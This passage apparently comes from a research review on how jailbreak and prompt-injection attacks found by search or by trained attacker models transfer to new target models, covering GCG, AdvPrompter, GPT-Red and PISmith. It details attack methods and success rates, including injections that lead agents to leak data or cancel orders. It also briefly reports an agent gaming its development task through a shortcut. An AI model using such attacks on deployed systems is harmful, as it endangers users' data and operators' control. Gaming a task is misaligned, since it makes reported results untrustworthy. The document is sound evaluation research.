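The push is partly just another sign of success, though, since any suffix that stops a model from refusing is likely to lower its refusal activations. Ball and colleagues therefore added the push to GCG's objective to see whether it would produce better suffixes. On Llama 3.2, the only model in this experiment, the share of request and suffix pairs that succeeded rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings. So the push probably does help cause success, but the absolute improvement is tiny.

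Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to attack, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama 3.2. Transfer from Qwen to Llama 3.2 succeeded so rarely that no property predicted when it would.

None of this evidence covers behaviors that models don't refuse, such as repeating a myth. The closest evidence comes from *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which optimized a prompt for solving chess puzzles for each model, then gave it unchanged to the other models, using the same 559 puzzles throughout. Four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, improved significantly with prompts made for other models, but the benefit depended on both the model the prompt was made for and the model that received it. Safety training is evidently not the only reason prompts transfer unevenly between models.

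Transfer also depends on the form of the prompt. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tests a soft prompt, a sequence of 80 vectors inserted where a model would normally convert words into vectors. The researchers optimized it on one model and applied it to others that use vectors of the same length. They conclude that such attacks fail to transfer where text attacks succeed. This is likely because models learn from much the same text, but each learns its own meaning for these vectors.

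Even among text prompts, those found by some search methods transfer much better than others. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) compares GCG with a method that samples injection prompts using a model's activations as a guide. When the researchers transferred the prompts to Llama 3.1, success fell from 58.6% to 5.55% for GCG and from 71.6% to 44.4% for the sampled prompts. The poor reputation of prompts found by search may therefore reflect GCG more than search in general.

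### Replaying a trained policy's prompts

Li and colleagues trained an investigator against Llama-3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then replayed its prompts on other models. Few others have published such a replay, but the developer of an investigator called GPT-Red did one among nine defending models.

Li and colleagues did the supervised fine-tuning of their main investigator on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. They worried that some of those users had been trying to jailbreak the chatbot, so they trained a second version on UltraChat's synthetic conversations. The table shows success rates for both.

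| Target | Harmful strings, real conversations | Harmful requests, real conversations | Harmful requests, synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (source) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in user message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

(For harmful requests on the source, Li and colleagues give 98% in another table.)

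Replay worked almost perfectly on a larger Llama, at least for harmful requests, whereas the GCG suffixes failed to transfer between two sizes of Llama 2. Replay's success rate on the closed models was much lower but well above zero.

The closed-model figures are more impressive if they took fewer tries, but the number of tries isn't entirely clear. Li and colleagues say they used the best of 25 prompts. According to their general description of the experiments, this means ranking 25 candidates by the probability that the target gives the wanted response and keeping the top one. If they ranked the prompts on Llama and sent only the top one to GPT-4o, 28% is the success rate of a single selected prompt. If they instead sent all 25 to GPT-4o and counted any success, a success rate of only 1.3% per prompt would produce the same 28%, assuming all requests are equally hard.

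The synthetic-data version gives more evidence about where the transfer came from. Both versions were trained with rewards on harmful examples, and both reached 100% on the source model. The synthetic version kept most of its success on the larger Llama, but successes on Claude fell from 13 in 50 requests to none. On GPT-4o, they fell from 14 to none with the prompt in the system message, and from 8 to 4 with it in the user message. The drops to zero are too large to be chance, though zero out of 50 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The drop from 8 to 4 could easily be chance.

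So reward training against Llama seems to have taught the investigator what works on Llama models, while much of what worked on GPT-4o and Claude seems to have come from the real WildChat conversations. Human-written jailbreaks are the most likely explanation. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, so any attacks in their messages were aimed at an OpenAI model. The investigator may have learned the style of those attacks and applied it to each new request. In that case, the replay partly measures how well old human jailbreaks work on newer models.

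However, the two data sets also differ in size and prompt length. After filtering, WildChat supplied about 110,000 training pairs and UltraChat about 1,050,000. The WildChat prompts had between 128 and 1,024 characters, while the UltraChat prompts had to be under 100 tokens (roughly 400 characters of English). An investigator trained on shorter prompts may write shorter ones, and length alone might help against closed models. The difference in size is less likely to be the cause, unless training on a million ordinary conversations removed something useful that the starting model had learned from the web.

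A third version, fine-tuned on WildChat with the jailbreaks removed and the length limits matched, would settle most of this. Replaying prompts that the WildChat investigator generated before DPO would also help. If they did about as well on GPT-4o as the final investigator's prompts, reward training contributed nothing to transfer to that model.

Human jailbreaks are also unreliable, because developers can collect them too. In the prompt-injection experiments with activation-guided sampling, manually written prompts failed completely on GPT-4o-mini, while the sampled ones still worked. The researchers suspect that commercial developers harden their models against familiar patterns.

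This explanation doesn't apply to every trained policy. Yin and colleagues trained their prompt-injection investigator against closed models, and nearly all of its success on new targets came from reward training. Li and colleagues trained against a single 8-billion-parameter model, which put much less pressure on their investigator to find anything that would also work on GPT-4o.

### Generators trained on search results

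Two systems from 2024 combined search with a trained policy. Liao and Sun observed that a GCG run passes through many working suffixes, and that the one with the lowest loss is not always among the best. They collected the working suffixes and fine-tuned a language model, AmpleGCG, to produce similar ones for any request. It writes hundreds in seconds, whereas GCG needs a new optimization for each.

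Paulus and colleagues built AdvPrompter in the same year. Its training alternates between searching for suffixes that make the target more likely to comply and fine-tuning the generator on those suffixes. The suffixes are readable text. The method needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients.

Both teams reported success on closed models that were not used in training. These were tests of zero-shot policy transfer because the generator wrote suffixes for the requests being tested, even though AmpleGCG's suffixes look just like those found by a search. The target models date from 2024 and are long out of date, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models. The designs are still useful because they separate two differences that are confounded when GCG is compared with a modern investigator.

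| | Near-random text | Readable text |
|---|---|---|
| **Search for each prompt** | GCG | A language model that revises a prompt repeatedly |
| **Trained generator** | AmpleGCG | AdvPrompter; the investigator of Li and colleagues |

The investigator of Li and colleagues differs from GCG both in being trained and in writing prompts in ordinary language. If its prompts transfer better, either difference could be the reason. Comparing AmpleGCG with GCG would isolate the effect of having a generator, and comparing AmpleGCG with AdvPrompter would come close to isolating the effect of readable text.

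### When the algorithm transfers instead

A search method can also be useful on a new model without reusing the prompts it found on old ones. In *Claudini* (2026), AI coding agents tried to improve GCG and more than 30 related algorithms. Each agent read the existing code and results, wrote a new version, tested it and repeated the process. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, ran 100 experiments on Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B in turn.

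During development, the algorithms searched for a suffix that would make a model output ten random tokens. Such a suffix has no use in a real attack, so the prompts from this stage could not have transferred to anything. The researchers then used the finished algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign, the Llama model hardened against such attacks. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best algorithms from Claude and from a second agent, Kimi K2.6, succeeded in all 50 test cases. The best older algorithm, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%.

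The comparison is slightly uneven because the automatic tuning used only Qwen, while the Claude agent moved through three models. The best algorithms from Kimi and Claude reached 92% and 84% on the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, with a tenth of the computation allowed.

A good score on held-out cases of the training task did not guarantee transfer. An agent based on GPT-5.5 noticed that it could place the wanted random string in the starting input, which made the development task nearly trivial. The shortcut also worked on held-out random strings, so the version that used it had the lowest loss of any agent's on them, but it did worse than the tuned older algorithm on Meta-SecAlign-70B. A legitimate version from the same agent had a much higher loss in development but reached 92%.

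"Transfer" here means running the algorithm from scratch on each new target, with access to the target's gradients. This takes much more compute than replay, which requires a single query. The researchers allowed $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations on the 70-billion-parameter model, enough for some 70,000 passes over a 100-token prompt at about two operations per parameter per token.

| What moves to the new target | Work there before the first usable prompt | Access needed |
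|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | None | Text |
| Investigator's weights | None, beyond sampling a prompt | Text |
| Gradient-search algorithm | A full optimization | Weights or gradients |

An auditor who can only send text to a closed model could run a better algorithm on an open model and replay the resulting suffixes on the closed one. The main experiments in *Claudini* don't test whether its suffixes still work when replayed this way. Zou and colleagues' finding about long optimization gives some reason to doubt it, since a stronger optimizer may overfit sooner.

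### The missing head-to-head test

None of these studies replays both prompts found by search and prompts from a trained policy on the same new target models. Li and colleagues compare their investigator with GCG, but only on each method's own source model, and they note that the GCG figures come from Llama 2 and a different set of test cases.

GCG's four suffixes reached 46.9% on GPT-4 and the investigator's prompts reached 28% on GPT-4o, but these percentages don't show which method transfers better. The targets are different models, and OpenAI released GPT-4o after GCG was already well known. The tests also differed in the number of requests (388 and 50), the judges, and probably the number of tries.

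The other published results support only weaker conclusions. Prompts from a trained policy can transfer almost completely to a larger model in the same family, while GCG suffixes failed to do so on Llama 2. Both have had some success on closed models. It is unknown whether training an investigator produces prompts that transfer better than readable prompts found by a good search.

A proper test would use one source model, one judge and five sets of prompts:

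- GCG suffixes
- readable prompts from a separate search for each behavior
- an investigator's prompts that succeeded on the source
- fresh prompts from the same investigator
- human-written jailbreaks with the new request filled in

The GCG suffixes should come from several independent runs, since runs vary so much. The behaviors should include some that models don't refuse, because nearly all the evidence from replaying prompts concerns harmful requests.

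Testing the five sets on 200 behaviors and three new targets, with ten tries each, would take 30,000 queries, far fewer than Huang and colleagues used to fine-tune an investigator for a single target. If the investigator's selected prompts beat its fresh ones but not the searched ones, then selecting prompts on the source model helped and the policy added little. If the human-written prompts did as well as the investigator's, the most likely explanation for Li and colleagues' closed-model results would be the conversations in WildChat.

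## GPT-Red: a developer's evidence at large scale

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, can run draft attacks on a new target, read the results and then submit the draft that worked best. Most of the investigators described so far get no such practice. OpenAI also trained GPT-Red at a much larger scale than the other investigators, with about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a recent production model.

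### Training against many targets

GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that training started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. In each training episode, an agent does an ordinary task, such as browsing the web, reading email or editing code. GPT-Red gets a goal, such as making the agent leak private data, and can change one part of what the agent will read, usually a single tool response or a few unimportant files.

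GPT-Red then works in a terminal with a tool that runs the target on a draft attack. The tool returns what the target did, feedback from judge models, and often the probabilities that the target assigned to its own words. These trial runs earn no reward. When GPT-Red finishes revising or runs out of time, it submits one attack. Automatic checks give zero reward to attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. If the attack is valid, the target resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns reward when the attack achieves its goal, and the target earns reward for resisting and finishing its task.

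The targets' weights therefore also change during training, an arrangement called self-play. As the targets get harder to fool, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier use of reinforcement learning to find attacks on the company's browser agent.

GPT-Red trained against many targets, up to and including GPT-5.5. In preliminary runs with a single target, the investigator often converged on a narrow class of attacks. This fits the earlier argument that training against only one target does little to teach an investigator to probe.

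### Part policy, part search

Running GPT-Red on a new target counts as zero-shot policy transfer, but the attack it submits depends on trial runs against that target, so each new case involves a small search. In one published example, GPT-Red wrote a script that ran five versions of an attack five times each, then submitted one that had worked all five times.

"Generalization" therefore means something different for GPT-Red than it does for Yin and colleagues. Their investigator generalizes to a new target if the prompts it writes without any feedback from that target work, whereas GPT-Red only needs its method of finding prompts to work, and its first several drafts may all fail. Amortization also saves less, because GPT-Red needs new queries for each new behavior or target, though presumably fewer than a search without training would need.

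An invented example shows how much the queries can matter. Suppose every model has exactly one of nine weaknesses, and an investigator knows one attack for each but can't tell in advance which weakness a model has. A single blind attempt succeeds 11% of the time. Nine blind attempts, chosen at random with repeats, succeed at least once with probability

$$1-(8/9)^9\approx 65\%.$$

If the investigator sees each result and never repeats a failed attack, nine attempts are always enough. The weights are the same in all three cases.

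Wallace and colleagues tested this advantage on an untrained attacker. They gave it the same number of queries either as independent attempts or in a sequence where it could see earlier results. The attacker did better in sequence, and the gap grew with the number of queries. Some of a querying investigator's success therefore comes from its harness, the software that supplies its tools and runs the test. An untrained baseline needs the same harness.

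The tool can also provide more information than most outsiders could get, since a tester of another company's model usually sees only text. GPT-Red's results are therefore better evidence of what a developer can do to its own models than of what an outside tester can do.

### Three tests outside the training set

OpenAI describes three tests on cases outside GPT-Red's training. They differ in what was new.

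| Test | Behavior | Environment | Harness | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios from a public competition | New | New | Same kind as in training | GPT-5.1, possibly new |
| Data theft from a coding agent | Familiar type | New scenarios of a familiar type | New | GPT-5.4 mini, unclear whether new |
| Vending machine | Probably new | New | Practice in a simulation, then the live agent | New agent, underlying model not named |

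*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2025 competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. OpenAI built an internal copy of the scenarios, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), these new attacks succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human attacks.

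Prompted versions of GPT-5.5 give a better idea of what training added:

| | One attack, no queries | Queries to the target allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no attack training | About the same as humans | Much better than humans |
| GPT-Red | No figure given in the text | 84% |

The important comparison is in the right-hand column, but GPT-5.5's score there appears only in a chart, and the text has only the claim that GPT-Red succeeds in "far more scenarios". In a second chart, GPT-Red is still ahead at equal numbers of queries, so the gain doesn't come only from querying more often. The empty cell would be the closest match to Yin and colleagues' zero-shot results.

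The human figure of 13% is puzzling because it can't be the share of the original scenarios in which at least one participant broke GPT-5.1. Dziemian and colleagues' benchmark of successful attacks includes at most nine per model and scenario, and 109 of its attacks are against GPT-5.1. Those 109 must come from at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. GPT-5.1 joined only for the last wave of the competition, so the share must be higher among the scenarios it faced.

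More likely, the 13% is an average over individual human attacks. Wallace and colleagues call their measure an average attack success rate. (Across all 13 models, 12.8% of the attacks that participants submitted for judging succeeded, though the match may be a coincidence.) If the 13% is such an average, OpenAI compared the average human attack, with beginners' attacks included, to the attack GPT-Red chose after practicing on the target. The participants had some practice too, since they could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. A fairer baseline would be the best human attack in each scenario. That baseline would be at least 32%, and GPT-Red may well beat it, but by less than the headline suggests.

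Even the best human attacks on GPT-5.1 might understate what people can do, because it received fewer attempts than any other model. Most models in the competition, including GPT-5.1, ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. It is unclear from the accounts of GPT-Red's test whether its target also ran without reasoning.

It is also unclear whether GPT-5.1 was a new target. Wallace and colleagues say only that the training targets were past models, up to and including GPT-5.5, which could easily include GPT-5.1. They also describe replaying attacks from training against "held-out GPT versions, including earlier models through GPT-5.2", which suggests that GPT-5.1 was not a training target, but "held-out" could also mean that the replayed attacks came from other models. OpenAI states that the scenarios and goals were distinct from those in training but doesn't make the same claim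 about the target. The test is therefore good evidence on new behaviors and environments but uncertain evidence on new targets.

Even if GPT-5.1 was held out, it is an older relative of the models that GPT-Red trained against, and OpenAI released it before starting to train its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. A new model with better defenses could be much harder to attack. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts on it succeed in the same setting.

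**Data theft from a coding agent.** The second test used ten held-out scenarios in which the investigator tries to make a coding agent, built on GPT-5.4 mini, send private data to an outsider. In this harness, GPT-Red could do the ten tasks in any order and apply lessons from one to the next. GPT-5.5 used the same harness, and each system made three independent runs.

GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks. GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. We would expect this pattern if training adds real skill, since a frontier model without this training can already do the easy tasks. The measured benefit of training therefore depends on how many hard tasks the test includes.

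With only ten tasks, each one changes the score by ten points. The tasks also aren't independent, because an approach that works on one can help with the next, so a single lucky discovery could account for several successes. Three runs reduce the role of luck, but a discovery that GPT-Red makes in every run could still be specific to this one agent.

OpenAI also describes GPT-Red as more efficient, measured by the number of tokens it writes and reads. Using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily mean sending fewer queries. In the training harness, GPT-Red could call the target many times using few of its own tokens by writing a short script. If the coding-agent harness also allows this, GPT-Red could use fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 while sending the target more queries.

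The scenarios were new, but leaking data was a standard goal in GPT-Red's training and coding agents were among its standard environments, so these count as new behaviors in a trained category. The harness had changed most, and GPT-Red evidently still worked despite the change.

**Vending machine.** The last test was against a live agent. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents on real-world work, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office using an agent that talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, get the agent to order an item worth over \$100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red practiced on a simulated copy, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals.

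The live attack therefore replayed prompts from the simulation, which OpenAI says closely mirrored the real system. The harder transfer was the earlier one, from the training environments to a simulated shop. No one reports how GPT-5.5 would have done in the same simulation. It did well on easy tasks elsewhere, so it might have achieved some of the goals too. The test shows that GPT-Red's attacks can work outside a benchmark, but we can't tell how much of that ability came from training.

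The other two tests targeted OpenAI models. The vending machine agent's underlying model isn't named, so this may also be the only test on another company's model. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, tested on models from several developers.

### Attacks that fail elsewhere

In an early training run, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against nine target models with fixed weights. When they replayed the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight, the attacks often failed. They conclude that GPT-Red had learned to inspect each target and tailor its attacks.

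This is compatible with a policy that transfers well. In the invented example with nine weaknesses, each successful attack works on only one type of model. If nine models each had a different weakness, replaying an attack that broke one of them would fail on the other eight, yet the investigator would break all nine. It would also break a tenth model with one of the same weaknesses. Only a model with some other weakness would require an attack that the investigator doesn't already know.

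Some of the replays may have failed because the attacks were unreliable, rather than because they were tailored to one model. An attack that works half the time on every model will fail in about half of its replays, even though it isn't tailored to any of them. Separating the two explanations requires rerunning each attack on the model it was found for and comparing that success rate with the rate on other models. Dziemian and colleagues did this for the human attacks, and many failed when rerun on the same model. For Claude and GPT models, the rerun success rate was at least 50%, so up to half of the reruns could still have failed.

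The nine models were also training targets, so the replay doesn't directly measure how well GPT-Red does on new models. But it suggests that a low replay rate is weak evidence that an investigator that can query its target would do poorly.

Replay works better in some directions than others. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful human attacks on all the competition's models. These are the results for attacks originally found on the most robust model and on a much weaker one:

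| Attacks found on | Number | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44% to 81% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on the more vulnerable models |

They suggest that an attack has to exploit a more general weakness to get past strong safety training. That may be right, but the two sets of attacks also come from different scenarios. In the main competition, participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and most models are probably easy to fool in those 13. Easy scenarios may therefore explain some of the attacks' apparent generality, and comparing the two sets within the same scenarios would show how much. Participants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, which would increase transfer between the two.

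GPT-Red's attacks show a similar pattern. Wallace and colleagues took attacks from its training and replayed them on other GPT versions, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. Replay may be good enough for a developer who wants to check an old model without running a new search. For a new and more robust model, it makes more sense to let the investigator query the target and search again.

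### What outsiders can check

All of GPT-Red's results come from OpenAI, which is keeping the model internal to prevent misuse, so outside groups can't rerun the tests without OpenAI's help. Dziemian and colleagues have released the competition's evaluation code, though not most of the attacks, so outside groups could repeat parts of the design with another investigator.

OpenAI has an interest in presenting GPT-Red as a strong attacker, because it advertises GPT-5.6 as robust partly on the grounds that it was trained against GPT-Red. But the results also embarrass OpenAI by showing weaknesses in its earlier models, including GPT-5.5, which was still recent. It seems unlikely that OpenAI invented these weaknesses. The baselines, especially the human one, deserve more suspicion than the reported successes.

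MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) provides a little outside evidence. It quotes Jessica Ji, a security researcher at Georgetown University, who considers self-play a good approach and calls the results "very promising", though she had not tested the model. The article also reports that researchers outside OpenAI independently found an attack very similar to one that OpenAI had presented as GPT-Red's discovery. OpenAI says that GPT-Red found it first, and has added an acknowledgment to the paper. The overlap supports the claim that GPT-Red finds real weaknesses, but it also shows that people could find this one without a model that was so expensive to train.

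MIT Technology Review also reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that take several turns of conversation, which human attackers handle easily, and at attacks that use images. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red received less training on both, and on getting models to give harmful answers. All three tests above involve prompt injection, so they are poor evidence of how well GPT-Red would elicit, for example, false beliefs or behaviors that a model conceals.

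The closest counterpart from outside OpenAI may be Shade, a trained attacker from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. Dziemian and colleagues note that evaluations of frontier models have used Shade, and cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5. A trained attacker that several developers use would suit a study of transfer between companies' models. The study would need the controls that are missing or hard to interpret in GPT-Red's results: a list of the training targets, an untrained model with the same number of queries, and a score for the trained model with no queries.

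## Failure analyses: changes that break a trained policy

When a trained investigator scores badly on a new case, the fault can lie with the investigator, the reward that trained it or the test, and each needs a different fix. More training may help an investigator that lacks a skill, but it won't help when every attempt earns the same reward or when the test measures the wrong thing. A few studies changed one part of the setup at a time, or nearly so, and their results suggest where the fault was.

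### A jump in target robustness

Yin and colleagues trained their prompt-injection investigators against one target after another. The runs below used the same starting model, training tasks, prompt template and learning algorithm, and differed only in the sequence of targets.

| Training targets, in order | Tested on | Success@1 | Success@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
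| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna, GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

The first two rows differ only in the first target. Training against GPT-4o-mini went well in itself, and the investigator learned to beat that model. According to Yin and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Luna then blocked nearly everything it had learned to write, so the second stage had almost no successes to learn from. (One sentence of their text names GPT-5-nano as the first target of the failed run, but their table shows that it was GPT-4o-mini.)

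It isn't clear why GPT-5-nano is so much better as a first target, because it is also easy to attack. On another benchmark, both PISmith, the algorithm used here, and the older RL-Hammer succeeded against it in most attempts. The prompts that four of the investigators wrote for the same test case may help explain the difference. The investigator trained on GPT-4o-mini used an approach that developers train newer models to reject, while the one trained on GPT-5-nano used a crude version of the approach that the later investigators refined. This is only one test case, but it suggests that the right kind of prompt has to earn reward against the first target, and that GPT-4o-mini was weak enough for the wrong kind to earn it.

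The last two rows show the effect of leaving out GPT-5.6-Luna. This comparison is less clean because the longer sequence also includes an extra stage of training. The shorter run might simply have needed more time.

The pre-stage test runs the frozen investigator on the next target before training begins. For GPT-5.6-Terra, it used the stage's 180 GitHub tasks, with ten attempts at each. The investigator trained only on GPT-5-nano failed all 1,800 attempts. The one that had also trained on GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, spread over 11 tasks. This was enough to start training from, and by the end of the stage that investigator could succeed on 105 of the 180 tasks.

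Yin and colleagues use the test to choose the sequence of training targets. If the frozen investigator has any success on the final target, training moves directly to it. Otherwise, training moves to the most robust of the other candidates on which the investigator has some success. If there is none, the procedure stops and the tester has to look for more intermediate targets.

Success@10 is the more informative of the test's two numbers. Only groups with both a success and a failure are useful, and with groups of ten, their share can't be much higher than success@10, which was 6.1% here. If the overall success rate of 1.9% had applied equally to every task, about 17% of groups would have been useful.

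Zero successes in 1,800 attempts doesn't prove that success was impossible, as Yin and colleagues point out. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could have been as high as about 0.17%. The run that started from zero didn't quite stay there, either. It ended with successes on 4 of the 180 GitHub tasks, and on those 4 more than half of its prompts worked. PISmith can change an investigator even when nothing succeeds, because its bonus for varied prompts has the weight

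$$\beta(\bar r)=\beta_{\text{base}}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\text{base}})\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{\tau_r-\bar r}{\tau_r}\right),$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\tau_r$ a threshold. When every attempt fails, $\bar r=0$ and the weight is at its maximum. The investigator then drifts toward more varied prompts with nothing to tell it which ones are better. Probably it stumbled on a few successes this way and learned those tasks without the skill spreading to others.

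The reward failed because it was the same for nearly all attempts, even though it judged each one correctly. Continued training on the hard target can't repair this, because that is what went wrong. An intermediate target did repair it. Training on an easy target at the same time as the hard one doesn't seem to be enough, since RL-Hammer does this and still ended at 0%.

Yin and colleagues don't report a pre-stage success rate on GPT-5.6-Luna for the GPT-4o-mini run. Their explanation of that failure is therefore an inference from the GPT-5.6-Terra case, though it is likely correct.

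### Training against one target

Before training GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments on chat tasks in which an attacker model tries to make a target model break its developer's instructions. The attacker started from an internal model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse, and it trained alongside the target, a small GPT-5 model. The researchers saved copies of both models during training and tested the saved attackers against the saved targets. Later attackers did better than earlier ones against almost every saved target, so training against newer targets generally didn't make the attacker worse against older ones.

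They also tried training the attacker alone. It then did well mainly against the target it had trained on and worse against held-out targets, and it was more likely to settle on a few kinds of attack. They give no figures, so we can't tell how large the loss was.

Self-play against one target often ended in the same narrow repertoire of attacks, even though the target changed during training. A changing target doesn't seem necessary to avoid this either, since the attacker in the replay experiment found different attacks for different models while all nine targets had fixed weights.

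| | One target | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| **Target's weights fixed** | Narrow attacks, worse on held-out targets | Different attacks for different targets |
| **Target trains too** | Often narrow attacks | GPT-Red |

The number of targets looks like the more important difference. But the four cells come from separate runs at very different scales, and Wallace and colleagues don't compare all four on the same held-out targets.

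An investigator trained on single targets can transfer. Yin and colleagues trained against one target at a time, and their investigator's fairly narrow set of strategies still worked on other models. Whether a narrow policy transfers depends on whether the next target shares the weakness it exploits.

Training rewarded attacks that beat the training target, and the investigator learned to write them, so the reward worked as intended. This failure came from the policy, which was too narrow.

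Whether continued training repairs a narrow policy depends on how often the policy still succeeds on the new target. On Muse-Spark-1.2, it succeeded often enough for further training to more than double success@10. Slingshot, Nellessen and Kachman's investigator, had a success rate on Claude 3 Haiku that rounded to 0.0% over 4,100 attempts, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model it started from. If all tasks were equally hard and training against Haiku used groups of 64 attempts, about 54% of the untrained model's groups would contain at least one success to learn from, compared with at most 3% of Slingshot's. Training on the wrong target had made the cold start worse, so it would probably be better to start again from the untrained model. A tester should therefore run the pre-stage test on both the trained policy and the untrained model.

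### Training for too long

An investigator can also get worse at goals it wasn't trained on while its training scores are still rising. The best example comes from NVIDIA. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15 goals, mostly kinds of offensive speech such as insults and profanity. They then tested it on six much more technical goals, such as making a model write code that imports software packages that don't exist. Most studies test on goals closer to the training goals.

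During training, a language model judged the target's responses using five yes-or-no questions written for each goal. The test on held-out goals instead used detectors from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. These detectors are ordinary programs that mostly search a response for certain patterns.

| Investigator | Training goals | Held-out goals |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.9% | 20.9% |
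| Chosen by validation score | 85.0% | 29.4% |
| Best of those trained against Qwen3-8B | Not stated | 37.8% |

Training raised success by 51 points on the goals used in training and by 8.5 points on other goals. Part of this gap may come from the change of judge, since the detectors could be stricter than the yes-or-no questions.

Padmakumar and colleagues then varied the number of epochs (full passes through the training data) for the investigator in the second row. Success on the training goals was highest after three epochs. Success on some held-out goals peaked earlier, and they suspect that the investigator starts to overfit to its training goals after the first epoch. The values for each goal appear only in a chart. With 29,400 held-out test prompts, sampling noise should be small, but the peaks might move if the training run were repeated.

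Their way of choosing the final investigator couldn't have caught this, because they picked the version with the best score on 100 validation prompts that all came from the training goals. A version they passed over did 8 points better on held-out goals (third row of the table). That version trained against a different target, so the number of epochs may not be the reason, but either way they chose the wrong investigator by relying on the validation score. Keeping a few goals out of training for validation would help. They would have to be different from the final test goals, which otherwise would no longer be held out.

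In earlier experiments, by contrast, Padmakumar and colleagues trained a separate investigator for each of three goals and tested it on that same goal after one, three and five epochs. Performance kept improving with longer training on two of the goals and peaked at three epochs on the third. This fits the idea that extra epochs mostly improve performance on the goals in the training data.

This failure also comes from the policy, and more training on the same goals makes it worse. Going back to an earlier version of the policy is an easy fix. Adding more varied goals should work better, though Padmakumar and colleagues don't test whether performance then peaks later.

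Li and colleagues saw a sharper and different kind of decline after too many rounds of DPO. It occurred on harmful strings, where the training strings were modeled on the test strings, so it was not a failure to generalize. The training pairs had probably become too similar for the investigator to learn anything useful from them.

No fixed number of DPO rounds was safe. In runs of up to 15 rounds, the 8-billion-parameter investigator that Li and colleagues report for harmful strings had 4 rounds, while the 1-billion-parameter one had 10. For harmful requests, both had 7. In their main jailbreaking experiments, they ran all 15 rounds and kept the investigator from the best round.

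An investigator's outputs seem to lose variety before its success rate falls. The best of the 15 DPO rounds sometimes had too little entropy to serve as a useful penalty in the next Frank-Wolfe stage, so the researchers used the investigator from the second round instead. A tester could watch entropy during training and treat a steep fall as an early warning.

The reward stayed accurate, but the training data deteriorated. More rounds of the same procedure would only add more bad data. One can fix this by going back a few rounds, or by restarting from the fine-tuned model with a penalty on old strategies, as Frank-Wolfe does. Frank-Wolfe was more stable, although it improved little after the first few stages.

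Rewarding variety directly is riskier. Padmakumar and colleagues tried an extra reward for attacks that differ from those of the untrained model. In one setup, success fell slightly on the training goals and rose on the held-out ones, and the successful attacks became more varied. In the setup that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the investigator hardly ever succeeded, even on its training goals. Padmakumar and colleagues couldn't explain the collapse, and its cause is hard to tell because the two setups differ in target, judge and number of epochs.

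### A description that no longer matches the test

Padmakumar and colleagues found that the trained and untrained investigators both had a success rate of zero on some held-out goals. The behavior descriptions caused these failures.

They had started from a one-line description of each goal and asked a much larger Qwen model to expand it into 100 specific examples and 20 ways of disguising the request. The investigator's input combined the goal with one example and one disguise. For some goals, the expansion had changed the task. One goal was to make a model leak personal data through the address of an image in formatted text. The expanded descriptions didn't make clear that the response had to contain an image, and an image was what the detector searched for. An investigator could do what its description asked and still score zero. (This goal is missing from their list of six held-out goals,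 so it isn't clear how much it affected the averages.)

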